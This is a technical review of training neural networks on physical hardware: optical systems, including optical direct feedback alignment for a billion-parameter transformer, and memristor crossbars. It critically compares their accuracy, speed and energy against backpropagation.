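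One clear advantage of the backward pass over perturbation is that the device runs each example only once, however many parameters it has. The amount of digital computation still depends on the size of the model. Running each example once matters when the hardware is slow. The crystal apparatus ran 200 times a second, and its MNIST network used the crystal eight times per image, so one pass through 60,000 images would take 40 minutes. Perturbation would need at least twice as many runs per step and many more steps.

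Wright and colleagues accept that physics-aware training can bring significant benefits only at inference, when the trained network is in use. They cite an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of the energy used by commercial deep learning. The device runs without the digital model once training is over, and over many uses a fast, efficient device could make up for the time and energy used in training.

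This is a reasonable defence, but the possible gain is limited. If inference uses 90% of the resources and that falls to zero, the other 10% is still needed, so the total falls by a factor of ten at most. Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2025), in *How to train an optical neural network*, make the same point in terms of time. They cite estimates that training takes 10 to 15% of a network's lifetime, and calculate that its share could exceed 99% if analog hardware made inference several orders of magnitude faster. They call physics-aware training a partial solution. The possible gain is larger for a network that stays in use much longer than average, and smaller if every copy of the device needs its own training.

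Moving data in and out limits the gain at inference too. Wright and colleagues calculate the limit for a device that matches a linear classifier on shrunken MNIST images. The digital classifier takes 1,960 operations, while loading the 196 pixels, rescaling them and reading ten outputs takes about 400. Even if the device's own computation took no time or energy, it could therefore improve on the computer only about fivefold. By the same reasoning, the gain for accurate classification of CIFAR-10 could be around 100,000-fold, because the computation is so much larger than the image. Reaching that gain would require a device that stores its own parameters, but in all the group's experiments the parameters went in with the data on every run.

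The preprint also estimates that some devices are more than a million times faster than a computer simulating them. This ratio is an upper limit on the speed advantage for useful tasks.

### Getting by with a worse model

Fitting an accurate model gets harder as devices get larger and more complicated. *Training Hybrid Neural Networks with Multimode Optical Nonlinearities Using Digital Twins* (2025) describes a network with an optical fibre as one of its layers. The fibre has no trained parameters, but the digital model used to compute gradients through it has 70 million. When the researchers disturbed the optics, accuracy fell. Updating the model then improved accuracy by nearly 40%.

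One remedy is to keep refitting the digital model during training. The Cornell group updated the model of its transistor circuit, the hardest of the three devices to model, every two epochs, using new random inputs and data from the training run. The model then only has to be accurate near the current settings, and refitting can correct for slow drift in the hardware.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Cambridge trained uncalibrated photonic circuits with a method they call asymmetrical training, described in *Asymmetrical estimator for training grey-box deep photonic neural networks*. The method treats the device as a grey box, which means the experimenters know how the neurons connect but not how each control voltage affects the light. It uses only the final output, whereas physics-aware training uses the measured output of every layer.

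The computer runs an idealised network with the same connections alongside the device. Each training example produces two errors, one from the device and one from the idealised network, and the computer sends both backward through the idealised network. It updates that network with its own gradient in the usual way. It updates the device with an average of the two:

ΔW_device = 0.5 × ΔW_ideal + 0.5 × ΔW_pseudo,

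where ΔW_pseudo comes from the device's error. As the idealised network learns the task, its own error shrinks and the device's error increasingly determines the update. The method still depends on a model's slopes pointing in roughly the right direction, but a standard formula for an interferometer's response to voltage can replace a fitted model.

The group tested the method on a silicon nitride chip with four inputs and four outputs. A 28-weight network identified three species of iris with 97% accuracy, the limit for an error-free version of the network. Ordinary backpropagation with the same rough formula reached 38%, close to guessing. Backpropagation after a quick calibration, the more informative comparison, reached 78%. A 48-weight network classified images of the digits 0 to 3, each compressed to eight numbers, with 84% accuracy. The error-free limit was 85%, and calibrated backpropagation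 reached only 33%.

These networks are very small, and the experiment only partly matched the sealed device the method is meant for. The group reused one chip for every layer and applied the activation functions digitally, so signals left the chip between layers, although the training rule did not use them. Their results for full-size MNIST (92%) and Fashion-MNIST (88%) come from simulations.

### A million trained phases

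Researchers have used free-space optics to apply physics-aware training to much larger networks. In *TRON*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) shine a laser off an array of tiny mirrors and through a material that scatters the light into a complicated pattern. Some mirrors display the data and others display trained parameters, each either on or off. A camera records the pattern, and its image becomes the input to the next pass, for up to 15 passes. The network has roughly 200,000 trained parameters.

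It identified organs in three-dimensional CT scans with 79.0% accuracy. Each scan has 21,952 values, far more than an MNIST image. ResNet-18, a standard digital image network, scored 90.7% in a version that processes the scans fully in three dimensions and 78.8% in one that does not. A simple digital network in the same comparison table scored 11%, but its parameter count implies a hidden layer of just two units.

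Training on the hardware was essential. When the group loaded settings trained only on the digital model onto the optics, the loss jumped to about the level of a random start, or worse, then fell quickly once training resumed on the optics. But the optics did not make training faster, because the task used only about 2% of the hardware's capacity, and at that level a training step could take longer on the optics than on a graphics chip running the model. The group therefore trained each candidate network on the model for 20 epochs, then on the hardware for another 25.

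The largest network trained this way by 2026 appears to be the one in *Multi-channel Optical Vision Model* (Momeni, Noetinger et al., 2026). The apparatus, at EPFL in Switzerland, displays 16 images side by side, applies an adjustable phase shift at every pixel and records the light with a camera. Each image has its own channel of 112 × 112 phases, and the light makes five passes, with different phases each time. That gives 16 × 112 × 112 × 5 = 1,003,520 trained phases, of which the hardware holds 200,704 at once. A single digital model supplies the gradients for all 16 channels, and the computer keeps refitting it to new measurements during training.

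In the first MNIST experiment, the million phases belonged to 16 separate classifiers with 62,720 phases each. Their accuracy averaged 86.9% and ranged from 80.8% to 91.2%. In the second experiment, all 16 channels received the same image. Each made a different binary classification, such as whether the digit belonged to a particular set of five, and the computer chose the digit that best fitted the results. This network used all its phases for one decision and reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for a linear classifier with 7,840 digital weights.

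On Fashion-MNIST, the network scored 83.2% with trained digital connections between the channels after each layer. The fully forward mode network, which measured its gradients with light, had 1.28 million phases and reached 92.5% on a smaller version of the dataset. All the EPFL scores are for validation data, which the group also used to monitor training, so they may be slightly high.

Momeni and colleagues also used six optical layers to produce image features for a digital language model, which wrote captions describing, for example, which digit or item of clothing appeared in each part of a picture. If those layers were the same size as the others, they had about 1.2 million phases. The captions closely matched the reference text, but they followed a fixed template, and the computer generated all the words.

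The group estimates that the apparatus performs the equivalent of about 10 billion operations per joule. The graphics card that Wright and colleagues used as a reference in 2021 performed about 100 billion. The two figures are based on different ways of counting operations, so their ratio is approximate, but the optical system was probably less energy-efficient than the 2021 card even at the forward pass.

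## A billion-parameter transformer trained with optical random projections

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks*, used light to help train networks including a 1.07-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as the EPFL apparatus, which trained about a million optical phases. The transformer's weights are stored digitally in the memory of a graphics card (GPU), and the light computes only part of the learning signal.

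The group comes mainly from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and LightOn, which built the optical device. Carron (2026), a co-author, announced in *How about pre-training a 1B GPT-2 with ranfom projections, bypassing backprop* that the journal PNAS had published the work as *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback alignment*.

### Random feedback instead of transposed weights

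Backpropagation gives layer k the error

δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀδₖ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₖ).

Direct feedback alignment (DFA) uses the error e at the network's output instead of the next layer's error, and a matrix of random numbers instead of the transposed weights:

δₖ = (Bₖe) ⊙ σ′(zₖ).

The random matrix Bₖ stays the same throughout training. The weight update has the same form in both methods. With DFA, every layer gets its error directly from the output, so all the layers can update at the same time.

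At first, the random feedback has little to do with how each weight affects the output. DFA works because the forward weights gradually adapt to the feedback, a process researchers call alignment. In a network with one hidden unit, for example, the unit multiplies its input by a weight a, and the output is the result times a weight b. Suppose the input and the target are both 1, a starts at 0, b starts at −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Backpropagation would multiply the output error by b to get the hidden unit's error. DFA instead multiplies it by a fixed random number, say 1, which has the opposite sign to b.

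The first step raises a to 0.5, and the output falls from 0 to −0.1, further from the target. But b changes in proportion to the hidden unit's value, which is now positive, so the second step raises b to 0.075. Now b has the same sign as the feedback, so the hidden unit's error has the correct sign. The output is 0.08 after the second step and 0.84 after the third.

Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues introduced random feedback in 2016, in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. Their method still passed the error back one layer at a time. A network trained with it misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. The same year, Arild Nøkland proposed the direct version, which sends the output error straight to each layer.

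### A scattering medium as the matrix

DFA's matrix never changes, and almost any random values work. *Photonic online learning* (2023) points out that a single piece of light-scattering material can therefore supply the matrix. Hardware for backpropagation, by contrast, has to multiply by the network's current weights, which change at every update.

Light entering such a material bounces many times before it leaves. Every point on the far side receives light from every input by many paths, so the light there is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are random complex numbers, and nobody needs to know them.

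LightOn calls its device an optical processing unit. At full resolution it takes about a million inputs and produces about two million outputs, so the material acts as a matrix with 2.3 trillion entries. A computer would need 4.6 terabytes to store them at two bytes each.

The material has to stay still, and over 20 hours the device's response to the same input kept a correlation of about 0.973 with its original response. In simulations on MNIST, a drift that reduced the correlation to 0.54 had no significant effect on accuracy, presumably because the weights can adjust to slow changes in the feedback.

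### One training step

The GPU first runs a batch of text forward through the transformer. It then calculates the error just before the final layer, which turns 2,040 numbers into a score for each of the 1,016 tokens in the vocabulary. The error for each predicted token is therefore a vector with 2,040 entries.

The device displays its input on an array of on-off mirrors like TRON's, so the computer first reduces every entry of the error to −1, 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the entries 0.6, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.1 become 1, 0, −1 and 0. The mirrors show the positive entries as one pattern and the negative entries as another, and the computer subtracts the second result from the first.

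Green laser light reflects off the mirrors, passes through the scattering material and reaches a camera. The camera records only brightness, which isn't proportional to the error, so the device compares each pattern with a fixed reference pattern r. If T is the material's matrix, then at each camera pixel the computer calculates

s = (|Tr|² + |Te|² − |T(r − e)|²) / (2|Tr|).

This is another way to get a product from three power readings, as the Stanford experiment did. If Tr is 2 and Te is 0.5 + i at some pixel, the three readings are 4, 1.25 and 3.25, and s = 2/4 = 0.5, the real part of Te. The values of s are proportional to e, so computing them amounts to multiplying the error by a fixed random matrix of real numbers. A complete projection takes four exposures. LightOn's earlier system, described in its 2020 poster *Light-in-the-Loop*, used holography for this step.

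The GPU sends the same result, a random vector, to the end of each of the transformer's 40 blocks except the last. Within each block, it uses ordinary backpropagation to carry this signal back to the first layer. It then calculates the weight changes and applies them with the Adam optimiser.

### How much of the training was optical

Wang and colleagues describe a billion parameters as a record for training with unconventional hardware. It is a record for total parameters, but none of the trained parameters are physical, compared with 24 on the Nokia chip. The experiment doesn't fit on any rung of the ladder of claims, because the forward pass and the update are digital and the optics replaces one part of the backward pass.

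The main text says that 400 million of the transformer's parameters received the optical signal directly, while the supplement gives 328 million for the same run. The lower number matches the architecture, since each block contains a two-layer network with 8.4 million parameters, and 39 of these total 328 million. Even these parameters do not all receive the signal directly, because the GPU has to carry it from each network's second layer to its first. The GPU then carries the signal further back to train the blocks' attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. The last block and the final layer learn by backpropagation from the exact error.

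### Two epochs of film dialogue

The training text was about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, so the network had nearly 900 parameters for every token. It processed the text in overlapping windows of only 24 tokens, so each token came up about 24 times per epoch. Two epochs required about 58 million predictions, each with its own optical projection. By the 6 × N × D rule, backpropagation on the same data takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

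Optical training took about 20 hours, which implies roughly 800 projections per second. The main text gives about 2 hours for backpropagation, and the supplement gives half an hour per epoch on a fast GPU. Optical training was therefore 10 to 20 times slower.

The group kept the context short to suit the hardware. A projection takes about the same time whether the error has a thousand entries or many more, so the device is most efficient with a few very wide vectors, but language models produce huge numbers of fairly narrow ones. With a context of 1,024 tokens, as in OpenAI's GPT-2, the group estimates that the same two epochs would have taken more than a month with optics and 100 hours with backpropagation. They ran about 2% of that training, and the loss fell at a similar rate to the main run.

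Wang and colleagues report that backpropagation and all-digital DFA finished with about the same training loss, while optical DFA learned somewhat more slowly. They plot the loss curves but don't list the final values for the main runs. A variant that also trained the final layer optically ended with a loss of 4.0, slightly higher than the main optical run. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 55, compared with 1,016 for random guessing.

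This comparison favors DFA because the group chose the learning rate and other settings by trying several combinations for 30 minutes each with optical training, then used the best one for every method. They also ran backpropagation with settings chosen for it, and they concede that optical training underperformed backpropagation.

The experiment also included a shallow baseline, in which only the last block learned and the rest of the network stayed at its random starting values. The baseline's loss fell too, so the evidence that the optical signal trained the other 39 blocks is the gap between the baseline and the optical run, not the falling loss alone.

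Digital DFA with errors restricted to −1, 0 and 1 closely followed the optical curve, so most of the difference between optical and ordinary DFA comes from this restriction and very little from the optics. This is good evidence that the device performs the intended calculation.

On 122,000 tokens of unseen text, optical training finished with the lowest loss. The other two methods had begun to memorise the small training set, and their test losses were rising. Optical training learned too slowly to reach that point. Doubling the amount of text and halving the number of epochs gave all three methods a lower test loss.

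After training, the network generated text in screenplay format, with characters' names in capitals and mostly recognisable words. Its lines had little logical connection to each other, which Wang and colleagues blame mainly on the short context.

### Climate maps and generated images

The group also tried a task better suited to the device: predicting global maps of surface temperature from maps of carbon dioxide and three other influences on the climate. The dataset, ClimateBench, has only 894 training examples, but each has 55,296 input values and 13,824 output values.

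| Network | Total parameters | Parameters said to receive the optical signal directly | Optical training | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, film dialogue | 1.07 billion | 328 million | 20 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Transformer, climate | 200 million | 134 million | 13 hours | 53 minutes |
| Fully connected, climate | 1.3 billion | 1.03 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Image generator, digits | 129 million | 35 million | 46.9 hours | 6.7 hours |
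| Image generator, animal faces | 129 million | 35 million | 14.2 hours | 2.1 hours |

The climate transformer predicted temperatures about as well with optical training as with backpropagation under the same settings. A published transformer, trained by backpropagation with its own settings and far more data, did better. The shallow baseline had the largest errors, which suggests that the optical signal was useful. Wang and colleagues stress that optical training did not outperform backpropagation even on this task.

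The fully connected network is a stronger example than the language model of optical training at the billion-parameter scale. Its listed layer sizes give 1.15 billion weights rather than 1.3 billion, but about 1.05 billion of these are in layers that receive the optical signal. It also did much better than the same network trained by backpropagation, though probably more because of the settings than the optics, since the group had again chosen the settings for optical training. Gradients in such wide layers need careful rescaling, and the camera's calibration happens to keep the optical signal at a steady scale.

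The image generators were diffusion transformers, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. On MNIST, all three methods produced recognisable digits, although backpropagation reached the lowest loss and its digits were sometimes sharper. The difference was larger for cat and dog faces, where the optically trained network produced plausible but blurrier animals, often against backgrounds similar in colour to the face.

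### Whether the optics saves time

Every run with a reported time took at least six times as long with optics. Wang and colleagues still argue that their method could be faster for very large networks. To test this, they timed fully connected networks of different sizes on one GPU, using 1,000 examples of random data. With 96 hidden layers of 3,080 units each, or about 900 million weights, optical DFA took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39.

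This 2% advantage comes from DFA, not from the optics. DFA doesn't have to carry the error back through 96 layers, and running it entirely on a GPU would save the same work. For small networks, optical DFA took about 3 milliseconds longer per example than backpropagation, mainly because running the mirrors and camera and transferring the data takes a fixed amount of time. Subtracting those 3 milliseconds from optical DFA's 13.09 suggests that the GPU alone could have run DFA in about 10 milliseconds.

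The group's own comparison with all-digital DFA supports this. Optical DFA took about 50 times as long for the smallest projections and, according to the main text, around 5 times as long for a projection with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. It was still 2% slower at the largest size that fitted in the GPU's memory.

Networks much larger than the one with 96 layers did not fit in the GPU's memory, so it was unclear whether optical DFA would keep its small speed lead over backpropagation at larger sizes. In tests reported in the supplement, Wang and colleagues moved gradients and optimiser state to the computer's main memory after each step, which let them time networks with up to 100 layers of 5,200 units, or 2.7 billion weights. The extra transfers slowed both methods, but optical DFA's lead grew. The group argues that the transfers don't favour the optics, because they happen after the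 gradients have been computed.

The new timings make it more likely that the speed advantage over backpropagation is real for networks of this shape. But they come from the same kind of random data and deep, fully connected network, and they cover a fixed number of epochs. The group acknowledges that backpropagation reaches a lower loss in the same number of epochs, so backpropagation might still reach any given loss sooner.

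The paper's best argument for the optics is that they save memory. A GPU running DFA has to store the random matrix, whereas the scattering material holds it physically, so the optical system can use matrices too large for the GPU's memory. In earlier measurements, the device was also faster than a GPU for projections with more than about 45,000 inputs and 45,000 outputs. A computer could instead save memory by regenerating the random numbers from a short seed whenever it needed them, but this would take more computation.

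It is also unclear whether language models need such large projections. Wang and colleagues note that the largest models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, but their method takes the error before the final layer, where its length depends on the network's internal width rather than the size of its vocabulary. They put that width at around 10,000 for the largest dense models, and at that size the optical version was still about five times slower than the GPU.

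The device's advertised speed of 1,500 trillion operations per second is for projections at full resolution. By the group's count, it performed about 6 billion operations per second in the language run.

The energy results are similarly mixed. For a network with 100 layers of 4,200 units, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, digital DFA 21.6 and optical DFA 19.6, so DFA accounts for about two-thirds of the saving and the optics for the rest. For the language run, optical training would use more than twice as much energy as backpropagation. The optical device draws 27 watts and the computer draws 77 while waiting, so 20 hours would take at least 2.1 kilowatt-hours. Two hours of backpropagation at the computer's average training power of 474 watts would take about 0.95 kilowatt-hours.

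### Whether DFA keeps up with backpropagation

Faster training steps help little if the network learns much less from each one. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) had already tested DFA on language models in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, using only GPUs. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the optical experiment, which used several of their adjustments to DFA.

They trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, about 25,000 times as much as the optical run used. They tuned the settings separately for each method and measured how the loss fell as training compute increased. The loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.071 for backpropagation, −0.040 for DFA and −0.019 for a shallow baseline. Ten times the compute therefore reduced the loss by about 15%, 9% and 4%. DFA trains the deeper layers, but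 it falls further behind backpropagation as the models grow.

Filipovich and colleagues also considered an ideal optical coprocessor that eliminated the compute needed for the backward pass and the weight updates. DFA would then need a third as much compute as backpropagation. Even so, DFA was never the better use of compute, because tripling its compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. The real optical system saves less compute, since the GPU still updates the weights and runs backpropagation inside each block.

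Wang and colleagues respond that FLOP is an ambiguous measure for optical hardware, so they prefer to compare training times. That is reasonable for the projection itself. But the ideal coprocessor case already counts the projection as requiring no compute, and the rest of the work runs on a GPU, where more arithmetic takes more time. Speed is also a practical obstacle, since one optical device running at 800 projections per second would need more than a year to process 30 billion tokens once.

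The scaling study also has limits. Its largest model had about half as many parameters as the optically trained transformer. Filipovich and colleagues accept that new techniques might make DFA work better, although several they tried did not close the gap.

Image networks show a similar problem as they get deeper. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-100. With the eight-layer AlexNet, DFA reached 48.0% accuracy and backpropagation reached 61.3%. With the 32-layer ResNet-32, backpropagation reached 68.0%. DFA reached 27.2% when the network was split into four sections that each received the random feedback, and 15.2% with 16 sections.

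Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed matrix. In backpropagation, the feedback to a layer depends on the current weights of the later layers and on which of their units are active for the current example, and a fixed matrix can't reflect either. They instead trained a small network alongside each layer to generate its feedback, which raised ResNet-32's accuracy to 55.4% with four sections and 50.5% with 16.

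Other successful variants also let the feedback change. Caillon's *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (2026) refines the feedback matrices using estimates of the true gradient and reports closing much of the gap to backpropagation. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists a layer-by-layer method that learns its feedback weights. The method trained the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet to an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. Plain feedback alignment did far worse.

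This is a difficulty for the optical approach, because the scattering material can't supply feedback that changes as the network learns. Nobody has to control the material, which is why it is cheap and enormous, but also why its feedback can't adapt.

### A programmable alternative on a chip

A programmable photonic chip could change its feedback, although it would be much smaller. *Silicon Photonic Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Filipovich, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that uses microrings, which are tiny loops of waveguide. Each microring acts on one wavelength of light and divides it between two exits. The difference in power between the exits gives a weight between −1 and 1, and heating the ring changes the weight. A row of rings can multiply an error vector, with one entry per wavelength, by one row of the feedback matrix.

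The group built two circuits with four rings each and measured 5,000 multiplications on each circuit. They then trained a network with 1.28 million weights on MNIST in software, adding random noise of the measured size to the feedback. Accuracy was 97.4% with noise from one circuit and 96.3% with noise from the other, compared with 98.1% without noise. The circuits did none of the calculations in the training runs, so the result belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder, although the abstract calls it an experimental demonstration of training.

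The simulation suggests that DFA can tolerate very imprecise hardware, since the noisier circuit was accurate to only about 3.3 bits. One reason is that each layer gets its error directly from the output, so noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. The group estimates that an array of 50 × 20 rings could use about one picojoule per operation with fast electronic tuning. The four-ring circuits used about a million times as much, and their heaters took 170 microseconds to change a weight.

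## Memristor crossbars trained to read handwritten digits

A memristor crossbar stores each weight as a physical property of the hardware, so every update requires applying voltage to imperfect components. The billion-parameter transformer avoided this by keeping its weights in a graphics card's memory. In *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks*, Li, Belkin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 3,996 weights in a crossbar. It read 91.71% of test digits correctly, although about one memristor in nine did not respond to programming.

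### Setting a conductance in two pulses

A voltage pulse changes a memristor's conductance by building or breaking a conducting path through a thin layer of oxide. The size of the change varies between devices and from pulse to pulse, which makes small, exact weight changes difficult. Li and colleagues dealt with this by putting a transistor in series with each memristor. The current rises as the conducting path grows, and the path stops growing when the current reaches the transistor's limit. The transistor's gate voltage sets this limit and therefore the final conductance.

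Raising the conductance takes one forward pulse of 2.5 volts, with a higher gate voltage than before. Lowering it takes two pulses, because a forward pulse cannot shrink the path. A reverse pulse of 1.6 volts first returns the memristor to a very low conductance. A forward pulse with a lower gate voltage then builds the path up to the new level. The resulting conductance rises almost linearly with gate voltage between 0.6 and 1.7 volts.

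Each weight is the difference between the conductances of two memristors. The circuit applies equal and opposite voltages to the two, and the wire they share adds their currents, which subtracts one conductance from the other. To change a weight, the computer moves the two gate voltages by the same amount in opposite directions. For example, if both start at 1.0 volt, the weight is about zero. Moving them to 1.02 and 0.98 volts makes it slightly positive, which takes one pulse on the first memristor and two on the second.

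The final conductance depends mainly on the gate voltage, so the computer doesn't have to check the result and try again. It does have to store a gate voltage for every memristor, because each update starts from the previous value. These stored voltages are in effect a digital copy of the weights. They probably help training, because a change too small for a memristor to reproduce reliably is still stored and adds to later changes.

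### From pixels to updated weights

The chip has 128 rows and 64 columns of memristors. The network uses all 64 columns, 54 for its hidden units and 10 for its outputs, one for each digit. The first layer has 64 × 54 = 3,456 weights and the second has 54 × 10 = 540, for a total of 3,996. Each weight uses two memristors, so the network uses 7,992 memristors.

A computer cropped each MNIST image to 20 × 20 pixels, then shrank it to 8 × 8 to fit the array. Each of the 64 pixel values became a pair of opposite voltages, each applied to its own row.

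In the forward pass, the crossbar multiplies the pixel values by the first layer's weights, and the computer reads the 54 resulting currents. It sets the negative ones to zero, as a ReLU does, and converts the rest to voltages for the second layer. It caps these at 0.2 volts, because higher voltages could alter the memristors. The second layer produces ten currents, which the computer turns into a probability for each digit.

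The backward pass runs in software, using weights read from the array. To read them, the experimenters applied a voltage to one row at a time and recorded the current in every column. This gives the matrix that the array actually applies, including the effects of wire resistance and stray current paths. Measuring each memristor separately would miss those effects and give slightly wrong values. The computer carries the error back through the matrix, calculates the weight changes for a batch of 50 images and sends new gate voltages to the chip.

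The experiment is therefore at the same level as physics-aware training, since the forward pass is physical and the backward pass and update are digital. Its digital model is unusually good because it comes from measurements of the array itself. Li and colleagues point out that the crossbar could also do the matrix multiplication for the backward pass, but their measurement system could not yet run the crossbar in reverse.

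Training took 1,600 batches, or 80,000 images, so some of the 60,000 training images were used more than once. The network classified 91.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly, 2.4 percentage points below an idealised simulation without defects. That simulation was about as accurate as an ordinary digital version, so this design could reach only roughly 94% even with perfect hardware. Small digital networks given full-size images reach about 98%. The shrunken images, small hidden layer and short training probably account for most of the four-point difference.

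### How training compensates for stuck memristors

The typical faulty memristor was stuck at a low conductance, about 10 microsiemens. If the faults fell at random, about a fifth of the pairs, or roughly 830 of the 3,996 weights, contained at least one faulty memristor (1 − 0.89² = 0.21). A faulty pair is still partly usable. If the memristor on the positive side has almost no conductance, the weight can be negative but not positive.

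Other weights can often make up for the loss. Suppose an output should be 1 when two neighbouring pixels both have a value of 1. A computer with no information about the fault might choose weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the first weight is stuck at zero, copying these values to the array gives an output of 0.5. Training on the array uses this measured output, so it raises the second weight to 1, which corrects the output. This works because neighbouring pixels in a digit are usually bright or dark together, but it fails when only the first pixel is bright.

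A hidden layer can also help a network tolerate faults, because the next layer can give less weight to a hidden unit with bad inputs. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a two-layer network tolerated stuck memristors better than a single-layer one. The bear-classification experiments by Renaudineau and colleagues also suggest that a hidden layer helps with imperfect hardware. Their single-layer network averaged 69.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in software, while their two-layer network reached 90.0%, compared with 93.8% in software. The two networks ran on different chips, however, so the number of layers may not explain the whole difference.

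Li and colleagues compared training on the array with copying weights to it, but only in simulation. With half the memristors stuck at a low conductance, training on the array still gave more than 60% accuracy. Accuracy with copied weights fell quickly as faults increased. Memristors stuck at a high conductance were much more harmful, even with training on the array. The simulation doesn't show how well copying would work if the computer knew where the faults were. Li and colleagues acknowledge that copying can be made more robust, but say that most methods need detailed information about the particular array.

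Six days earlier, Merrikh Bayat, Prezioso and colleagues (2018) had published a test of this on real hardware in *Implementation of multilayer perceptron network with highly uniform passive memristive crossbar circuits*. They built a network with 214 weights from two 20 × 20 crossbars. It classified 4 × 4-pixel patterns as stylised versions of the letters A, T, V or X. The test patterns were copies of the training patterns with one pixel flipped, which made some of them hard even for people to identify.

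| Version of the network | Accuracy on training patterns | Accuracy on test patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 82.3% |
| Weights copied to the chip, ignoring faults | 95% | 79.1% |
| Weights copied to the chip, with faults included in the software model | 100% | 81.4% |

Including the faults in the software model recovered most of the lost accuracy. On a task with three patterns, training on the device reached 70%, while both methods of copying reached 100%.

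The crossbars had no transistors to control the conductance, and the training used pulses of a fixed size. The memristors needed different voltages to switch, so the same pulse could change one much more than another. When copying weights, the group instead measured each memristor after a pulse and adjusted the next one. Training can compensate for a stuck memristor only if enough of the others change by roughly the right amount. Li and colleagues' transistors made the changes in conductance much more predictable.

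Extra hardware can also make copied weights more reliable. In *Layer ensemble averaging for fault tolerance in memristive neural networks* (2025), Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues put three versions of each layer on faulty hardware and averaged their outputs. When the network had to learn several tasks, this raised average accuracy from 61% to 72%, less than one percentage point below the software version. The approach uses about three times as many memristors. Training on the device requires neither the spare copies nor a map of the faults, a practical advantage even when other methods are equally accurate.

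### Half a million memristors in simulation

Li and colleagues expected a larger array to bring the accuracy much closer to that of digital hardware. They simulated one with 1,024 rows and 512 columns, which they thought would probably be available in the near future. The simulated network had 484 inputs, 502 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 247,988 weights and 495,976 memristors. After 20 passes through the training set, it read 22 × 22 pixel digits with 97.3% accuracy, again with 11% of the memristors stuck.

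A list of prototypes compiled by Aguirre and colleagues includes a two-megabit memristor chip for recognising digits. It has about four times as many cells as the simulated array, but it only runs networks trained elsewhere. The largest network that Renaudineau and colleagues trained in 2026 used 8,064 memristors, only 72 more than the 2018 network. Both networks ran on 128 × 64 arrays.

Training a larger network takes more than a larger array. Training requires many rounds of writing, 1,600 in the digit experiment, whereas a chip that only runs a finished network needs its weights written once, and the programmer can take time to correct each one. Renaudineau and colleagues identify the energy and wear from repeated writing as major obstacles, along with the extra circuits that a backward pass requires.

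Some digit-recognition work is still smaller than the 2018 experiment. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) uses 8 × 8 images and a single layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. The paper calls the training "hardware-in-the-loop", but the crossbar is a software model based on measurements of real memristors, so the result belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder.

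### Adjusting a network after digital training

Training a network on a computer first and then adjusting only part of it on the chip reduces the amount of writing to the memristors. Peng Yao and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this in 2020 with a convolutional network for MNIST, described in *The efficient implementation of a full convolutional neural network*. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image, so it processes every part with the same few weights.

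The group trained the network in software, then copied its weights to a system with eight arrays of 2,048 memristors each. The kernels have 936 weights in total and took up two arrays, so three copies, which could process different inputs at the same time, would fill six. That leaves two arrays for the final layer, enough for at most 2,048 weights at two memristors per weight.

Errors in writing the kernels to the memristors made the three copies slightly different from each other and from the software version. Correcting every kernel would have taken a lot of precise programming, so the group retrained only the final layer, using outputs measured on the hardware. This reduced the error rate on the training images from 4.8% to 2.9% with the first copy, from 6.4% to 4.2% with the second and from 5.9% to 3.4% with the third.

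The finished network scored above 96% on MNIST, higher than Li and colleagues' 91.71%. But training on the memristors added only about two percentage points, and the rest came from earlier training on a computer. The network also had the advantage of a convolutional design, which suits images better than a small fully connected network does.

The memristors did the multiplications for the convolutions and the final layer. According to Aguirre and colleagues, software handled the activation function, the output probabilities and pooling, which shrinks the image between layers. The circuits for digitising the outputs and programming the weights were also separate from the memristor chip.

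*Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Tsinghua chip that combines more of these parts and is designed for devices that need to adapt to a new owner or setting. It contains several memristor arrays and all the necessary supporting circuits, according to Ukrainian News' *Scientists develop fully integrated memristor chip with low energy consumption*. In a commentary, *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning*, Wenjun Li (2024) highlights the chip's ability to recognise objects against noisy backgrounds.

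Renaudineau and colleagues note that this chip trained only the second layer of a two-layer network. The system can compare that layer's output with the target directly, so it doesn't have to send an error back through any weights. This makes on-chip learning much simpler, but the first layer can't adapt. If a new task depends on features that the first layer doesn't detect, retraining the second layer can't help much. This work is therefore better evidence that memristors and learning circuits can work together on one chip than that memristors can train a whole network.

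### Backpropagation in six devices

van Doremaele, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware implementation of backpropagation using progressive gradient descent for in situ training*, did build a backward pass, but for a far smaller network. Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which makes six weights, or nine parameters with a bias for each hidden and output unit. The weights are organic electrochemical devices, in which a voltage on a third terminal changes how well a strip of plastic conducts.

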